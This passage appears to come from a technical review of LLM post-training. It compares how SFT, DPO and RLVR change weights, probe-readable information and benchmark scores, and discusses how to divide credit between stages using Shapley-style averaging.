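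Zhu and colleagues don't think that rounding explains everything, because small steps in a consistent direction would add up in the 32-bit copy and eventually show. They compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They infer that the pretrained model influences which weights get the larger updates.

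The sparsity is still real for someone running the finished model in bfloat16, because a weight whose stored value hasn't changed can't contribute to a change in behaviour. But rounding undermines the idea that preference tuning by its nature acts on only a few weights. To test that idea, researchers would need to run SFT and DPO with the same learning rate and number of steps, then compare the results at full precision.

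### The direction of the weight changes

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) measured the direction, rather than the size, of the weight differences from base to SFT and from SFT to DPO. A layer's input activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the study used the 50 main ones. Its score is the share of a weight difference that lies along these directions, divided by the share expected by chance, so a randomly oriented difference would score 1. The table gives the scores for the matrices that determine each token's attention weight.

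| Model | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO | Base to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.71 | 2.67 | 1.70 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.18 |

The OLMo 2 scores also give a rough idea of the relative size of the SFT and DPO updates. DPO's update scores 2.67 on its own, but including it hardly changes the combined score for the total difference from the base model. If DPO had supplied a tenth of that difference, measured by squared size, and its changes were unrelated to those from SFT, the combined score would have risen to about 1.81. DPO's share was therefore probably well below a tenth. Comparing the base and DPO models mostly measures the effect of SFT, and doesn't show that DPO's changes were more strongly aligned with the main input directions.

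Ruscio and Thompson left two public DPO checkpoints out of their averages. One, based on Llama 3 8B, had almost no weight difference in the matrices they studied, and the other, based on Qwen2.5 7B, was identical to its SFT model to four decimal places. A researcher who used either one without checking it might conclude that preference tuning does nothing, when the training may have been very weak or have failed.

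In a separate experiment, Ruscio and Thompson matched the training settings of the two methods. They started from the same briefly tuned version of Pythia-410M, a small base model, and trained one copy with SFT and another with DPO, using the same learning rate and batch size for 128 steps. The copies scored similarly, 3.52 for SFT and 3.74 for DPO, so the large differences in the public OLMo 2 checkpoints may not come from the methods themselves. However, the DPO copy had barely learned the preferences, since its margin between preferred and rejected answers improved on only 46% to 55% of the test pairs. The sizes of the two updates aren't reported, so the experiment can't show which method moves the weights further under equal settings.

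### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

Two updates can change the same number of weights by the same amount and still differ in whether they affect behaviour. Suppose a model's decision to give in to a user's objection depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of 4,000 activations. Every activation is 1, and the score starts at −2. The probability of giving in is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), or 12%. Raising every weight by 0.001 adds 4 to the score and brings the probability to 88%. If half the weights rise by 0.001 and the other half fall by 0.001, the score doesn't change and the probability stays at 12%.

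A large weight change can also have no effect on the output. If one layer multiplies a signal by 2 and the next by 3, the result is six times the original. Changing the two weights to 6 and 1 gives the same result.

Ruscio and Thompson showed that the direction of a weight change matters by editing Pythia-410M. They used the output layer to find a direction associated with a set of words, including capital cities and chemical elements, then weakened the weights along it. This lowered the log-probability of the expected word by 3.8 to 4.1 nats, leaving its probability at about 2% of its previous value. Random edits of the same size lowered the log-probability by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats on average. The targeted edit also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity by 31% to 65%.

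Training is more like the targeted edit than the random one, because each gradient points in a direction that affects the loss. A small DPO update can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, such as the rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3. Counting the changed weights would not show whether sycophancy had gone up or down.

Different sets of weights can also produce similar improvements. In another of Ruscio and Thompson's experiments, LoRA training on only the matrices that control attention achieved 83% of the improvement in SFT loss that came from training all the main types of matrix. Training either of two other groups did about as well as training all the main types. So even if a stage mostly changed one part of the network, the new behaviour may not have required changes there.

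### What a probe can read after each stage

A probe gives a measure closer to behaviour by testing whether the activations contain the information the model needs for a task. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested this with a memory task. Each prompt lists several names, each with a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a request for one name's task. The model succeeds if it gives the correct word a higher score than the other possible tasks. The probe is used to identify the same word from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

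| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures per 400 prompts | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| SFT | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | levelled off |
| RLVR | 48 | levelled off |

SFT raised the model's log-odds of success by 1.71 and DPO raised them by 0.19. With only 400 prompts, DPO's improvement from 58 failures to 49 could easily be chance. The scoring considers only the possible tasks, so it doesn't penalise the base model for tending to continue with some other kind of text. The gain from SFT is therefore unlikely to be just a change from continuing a document to answering.

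Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation. The probe could already identify the right word 78.7% of the time in the base model, so much of the necessary information was present before SFT. SFT may have added information or made existing information easier for a simple classifier to read. The correlation between the model's own ranking of the possible answers and the probe's also rose from 0.367 to 0.667, which would fit either explanation.

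High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is a separate classifier trained on the correct answers, and it may rely on patterns that have little effect on the model's choice.

A probe that isn't retrained can also exaggerate how much a later training stage changed the model. During RLVR on coding tasks in an Olmo 3 model, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore occurred because the old probe no longer fit the model's activations.

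The results are reasonable evidence that SFT improved recall in OLMo 2 much more than DPO did. But the memory task covers one narrow ability in one model, and a probe for recall can't show whether DPO changed other things, such as the model's tone or its readiness to agree with a user. Ravulapalli and Chadha have also not yet released all the data and code behind the OLMo 2 figures, so other researchers can't fully reproduce them.

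## Dividing the credit when the stages depend on each other

Most comparisons between checkpoints measure the stages in their usual order, with instruction tuning applied to the base model and preference tuning applied afterwards. The gain recorded for preference tuning is therefore a gain over the instruction-tuned model. The same preference data might have added more or less if the developers had used it first.

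One reason is that two stages can teach the same thing, in which case the first one gets the credit. Stages can also help each other, especially when the later one trains on text that the model writes itself, which Zhao and colleagues call on-policy learning. The earlier stage then determines what text the later one trains on. If a model never writes out solutions step by step, rewarding correct solutions can't make step-by-step ones more common.

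Saving more checkpoints along the same sequence doesn't solve this problem, because each stage still appears in only one position. Dividing the credit requires models trained without one of the stages or with the stages in a different order.

### A worked example

In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on problems where the goal is to find the best series of decisions over time, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each month. The model reads a description in plain English and writes code to compute the answer. They compared six versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 132 textbook problems.

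| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| SFT | 34.1 |
| GRPO | 23.5 |
| DPO | 18.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 40.2 |

GRPO, which here used a reward for working code and correct answers, added 24.2 points after SFT but only 14.4 on its own. SFT added 25.0 points, so the two stages look almost equal in the usual order, with SFT first. If GRPO had come first and the final score had been the same, GRPO would be credited with 14.4 points and SFT with 34.8.

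One solution is to average each stage's gain over both orders. If S₀ is the starting score, S_A and S_B are the scores after one stage alone, and S_AB is the score after both, then

credit(A) = ½ · [ (S_A − S₀) + (S_AB − S_B) ]

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It gives SFT (25.0 + 34.8) / 2 = 29.9 points and GRPO (14.4 + 24.2) / 2 = 19.3 points, which add up to the whole rise from 9.1 to 58.3.

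The gains from training with each method alone add up to 39.4 points, and another 9.8 points appear only when a model gets both. The formula splits these 9.8 points equally by convention. For a developer who already has an SFT model and is deciding whether to add GRPO, the relevant figure is the 24.2-point gain, not the average.

The extra 9.8 points also depend on the measurement scale. In log-odds, GRPO adds 1.12 alone and 1.00 after SFT, so the stages no longer seem to help each other. The division of credit depends less on the scale, with SFT getting about 60% either way.

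The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the 29.9 points measure what SFT adds when it teaches a specialised task, not the effect of that earlier tuning. The average also assumes that GRPO followed by SFT would end at 58.3, but none of the six versions was trained in that order. SFT might overwrite some of what GRPO had taught, which would lower the final score.

With DPO in place of GRPO, the second stage adds 9.8 points alone and 6.1 after SFT. Averaging each stage's two gains gives SFT about 23 points and DPO about 8. The two stages seem to overlap slightly, but the difference between 9.8 and 6.1 is only five problems out of 132 and could easily be chance. The 9.8 points may also include some of SFT's effect, because Zhou and colleagues built the preference pairs from correct and incorrect answers written by their SFT model.

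### Olmo 3 with and without each later stage

Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Every version had SFT first, and then either DPO, 1,000 steps of RLVR, both, or no further training. The table shows the average score across ten benchmarks and the individual scores for four of them.

| Training | Average | GPQA (science questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | IFEval (instruction following) |
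|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO adds 2.6 points to the average when it directly follows SFT. Of the two versions with RLVR, the one that also had DPO scores 2.2 points higher. RLVR adds 1.8 points directly after SFT and 1.4 after DPO. Averaged over both positions, DPO gets 2.4 points and RLVR 1.6. DPO has the larger gain whichever stage comes first, but this again assumes that both orders reach the same final score, because nobody ran RLVR before DPO.

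The individual benchmarks are less consistent. On GPQA, RLVR lowered the score by 3.1 points after SFT but raised it by 1.6 after DPO. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the score by 2.9 points after SFT but lowered it by 1.7 after DPO. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each score comes from a single run. On IFEval, RLVR made the larger change whether it followed SFT or DPO.

The two RLVR runs also used slightly different problems, because the team removed from each run the problems its starting model already solved easily. This probably matters little, since the SFT model performed about equally well with either set.

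Every version had SFT, so we can't use the table to work out SFT's share of the credit. Dividing the credit among three stages would require eight models, one for each combination of stages, and this test has four.

A stage can also contribute something that doesn't show in the scores measured right after it. Limiting the length of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but after RLVR the model did better than one trained from a higher-scoring DPO checkpoint without the limit. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during the smaller model's RLVR. Dividing the credit by the change in score at each stage would count the loss against DPO and credit RLVR with the recovery.

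The same problem affects distances between models. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that RLVR on school maths problems could reach the same training reward from the SFT checkpoint as from the DPO checkpoint, but the model moved further in KL divergence when it started from the SFT checkpoint. The size of the RLVR change therefore depended on whether DPO had already moved the model part of the way.

### Training without instruction tuning

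Some experiments skip SFT and apply preference tuning or reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) included such experiments in *Balancing the Budget*, a study of how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and several smaller models, and trained each separately on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

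Applying DPO directly to base models did little or nothing for the smaller ones. Larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but made only modest gains in mathematics. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to maths problems, checking whether each was correct, contained any step-by-step reasoning and followed the required format exactly. The base model often gave a single word or phrase, although it was told to show steps. DPO with 10,000 examples produced some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the exact format. Using a tenth of the examples for SFT before DPO largely fixed the format and greatly improved the scores.

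The DPO penalty helps explain this because it discourages large departures from the starting model, and a worked solution in the required format is a large departure from a one-word answer. When Raghavendra and colleagues weakened the penalty, mathematics scores rose slightly. In a blog post about the work, Raghavendra adds that a model that has already learned the style from SFT can use the preference signal to improve its accuracy instead.

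These results make SFT look essential, but only in small amounts. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, using most of the examples for preference tuning worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The first few hundred SFT examples can therefore help far more than the same number of preference pairs, while later ones help less.

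Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can get further without SFT. Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch starts from the 7-billion-parameter base model. Its scores on competition mathematics rose sharply for the first couple of hundred steps, then more slowly, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose. As a control, Ettinger and colleagues trained with random rewards, which produced no improvement. *Primitives and Paths (2026)* describes other experiments in which reinforcement learning substantially improved reasoning even from checkpoints taken partway through pretraining.

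However, RL-Zero didn't have to learn a chat format. Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better than the usual templates, whose special markers for reasoning were mostly absent from the midtraining data. They wrote a prompt for each subject and also removed special formatting from the test questions. RL-Zero also depended on the reasoning data in midtraining. An early base model that had seen too little of it didn't learn to write longer answers, check its work or go back and correct mistakes.

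Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how little SFT is enough. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. The model solved 35.0% of problems after GRPO without SFT, though its reasoning was badly formatted, and 60.7% when SFT on correct solutions came before GRPO.

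They then replaced the SFT data with eight addition problems, each in the right format but with a wrong answer. One example gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After GRPO, this model reached 69.3%. Measured the usual way, by removing the stage, those eight examples added 34 points, although they can't have taught the model any mathematics. They apparently gave it a format in which GRPO could find correct solutions.

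The 69.3% may not be reliable, since eight correct additions in the same format led to only 60.9%. A gap this large between two tiny datasets suggests that chance had a substantial effect. But both results are far above 35.0%, so the benefit of learning the format first is clearer than the benefit of wrong answers.

Misra and colleagues also put realistic mistakes into full GSM8K solutions. Accuracy was 43.6% after SFT on correct solutions alone and averaged 13.8% after SFT on entirely corrupted data. GRPO raised both to about 60%, so it added about 17 points in one case and 46 in the other. The gains differed entirely because of the models' accuracy before GRPO.

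### Equal scores before reinforcement learning

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* that two checkpoints with similar scores can gain very different amounts from later training. A checkpoint's score therefore doesn't capture everything that matters for that training. The researchers prepared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in two ways, using the same larger model as the teacher. In SFT, the student imitated the teacher's correct solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own solutions and the teacher gave feedback on every token.

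Before RLVR, the two groups of checkpoints had similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead. After 260 steps of the same RLVR, the SFT group reached 33.4% to 36.8% and the distillation group 38.5% to 43.1%. The distillation group was still improving, while the SFT group had mostly stopped by step 100. Differences in the initial variety of the models' outputs didn't explain the gap. Acikgoz and colleagues think distillation may prepare a model better because it trains on the kind of text the model will write during RLVR.

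Their experiments also cast doubt on the averaging formula's assumption about the end point. When RLVR came first, the student reached 38.5%, and distillation then lowered its score to 28.4%, 10 points below even the worst model trained in the opposite order. The two sequences used different problem sets and numbers of steps, so order may not explain the whole gap. Still, a later stage can undo the gains of an earlier one. If SFT did this after GRPO in Zhou and colleagues' test, the average above would give SFT too much credit.

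A higher score before reinforcement learning can be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a smaller set of examples, or raising the learning rate, can improve mathematics scores after SFT without producing a better model after reinforcement learning. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after SFT barely correlated with accuracy after GRPO.

The evidence for preference tuning is thinner. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code and compared DPO with ORPO, another preference method, from checkpoints with different amounts of SFT. With five passes through the SFT data instead of one, DPO's final score was 34.9% higher in relative terms and ORPO's was 14.5% higher. ORPO did better after one pass, but DPO overtook it as SFT continued, so the choice of SFT checkpoint can decide which preference method looks better. The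 final scores include whatever the extra SFT contributed, so they don't show how much DPO's own gain grew.

### What a clean comparison would need

A clean comparison of instruction tuning and preference tuning would include at least five models: the base model, one with SFT alone, one with preference tuning alone, and one for each order of the two stages. The last two would test whether the order changes the final score. If it does, researchers can still average each stage's gain across the two orders, using each order's own final score, but the total gain to be divided will differ between the orders.

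Both stages should use the same prompts and answers from the same source. For example, SFT could train on the preferred answers, while preference tuning trains on those answers paired with rejected ones. Otherwise, a difference between the stages may only reflect who wrote the answers. Ettinger and colleagues came close when they compared further SFT with DPO on Olmo 3, but both runs started from a model that had already had extensive SFT. Liu and colleagues' survey experiments also began with SFT. The shared answers shouldn't come from the SFT model under test, because the model trained only on preferences would then learn from the SFT model's output.

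The stages also need similar amounts of training, but equal numbers of examples can take very different amounts of computing time. *R3* (2025), a study of models that rate answers, compared SFT on 14,000 examples with SFT on 7,000 followed by RLVR on the other 7,000. The results were about equal on most tests, but SFT alone took about 8 GPU hours and the combination took about 40. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that GRPO took about eight times as long as DPO on the same hardware. A fair test would therefore report one comparison with equal numbers of examples and another with equal computing time. It should also tune the learning rate separately for each stage, so that a poor setting doesn't make one seem less effective than it is.

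The baseline should be a base model prompted with a few worked examples in the required format. If training on eight wrong additions can make such a difference, a prompt may provide some of the same benefit. Without this baseline, SFT would get credit for teaching a format the user could have supplied. The model trained only on preferences should get the same prompt, and the scoring should separate format from correctness, as Raghavendra and colleagues did by hand.

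Each model would also need several training runs. The extra gain from combining two stages is calculated from four scores, so it contains the errors of all four. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the extra gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. On that assumption, the apparent overlap of 0.4 points between DPO and RLVR in Olmo 3's average would be far too small to be evidence of a real overlap.

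The number of runs is manageable for small models. Raghavendra and colleagues completed more than 1,000, using LoRA to reduce the compute needed. But full fine-tuning can change a model much more than LoRA does, so at least some of the comparisons would need runs that update all the weights.
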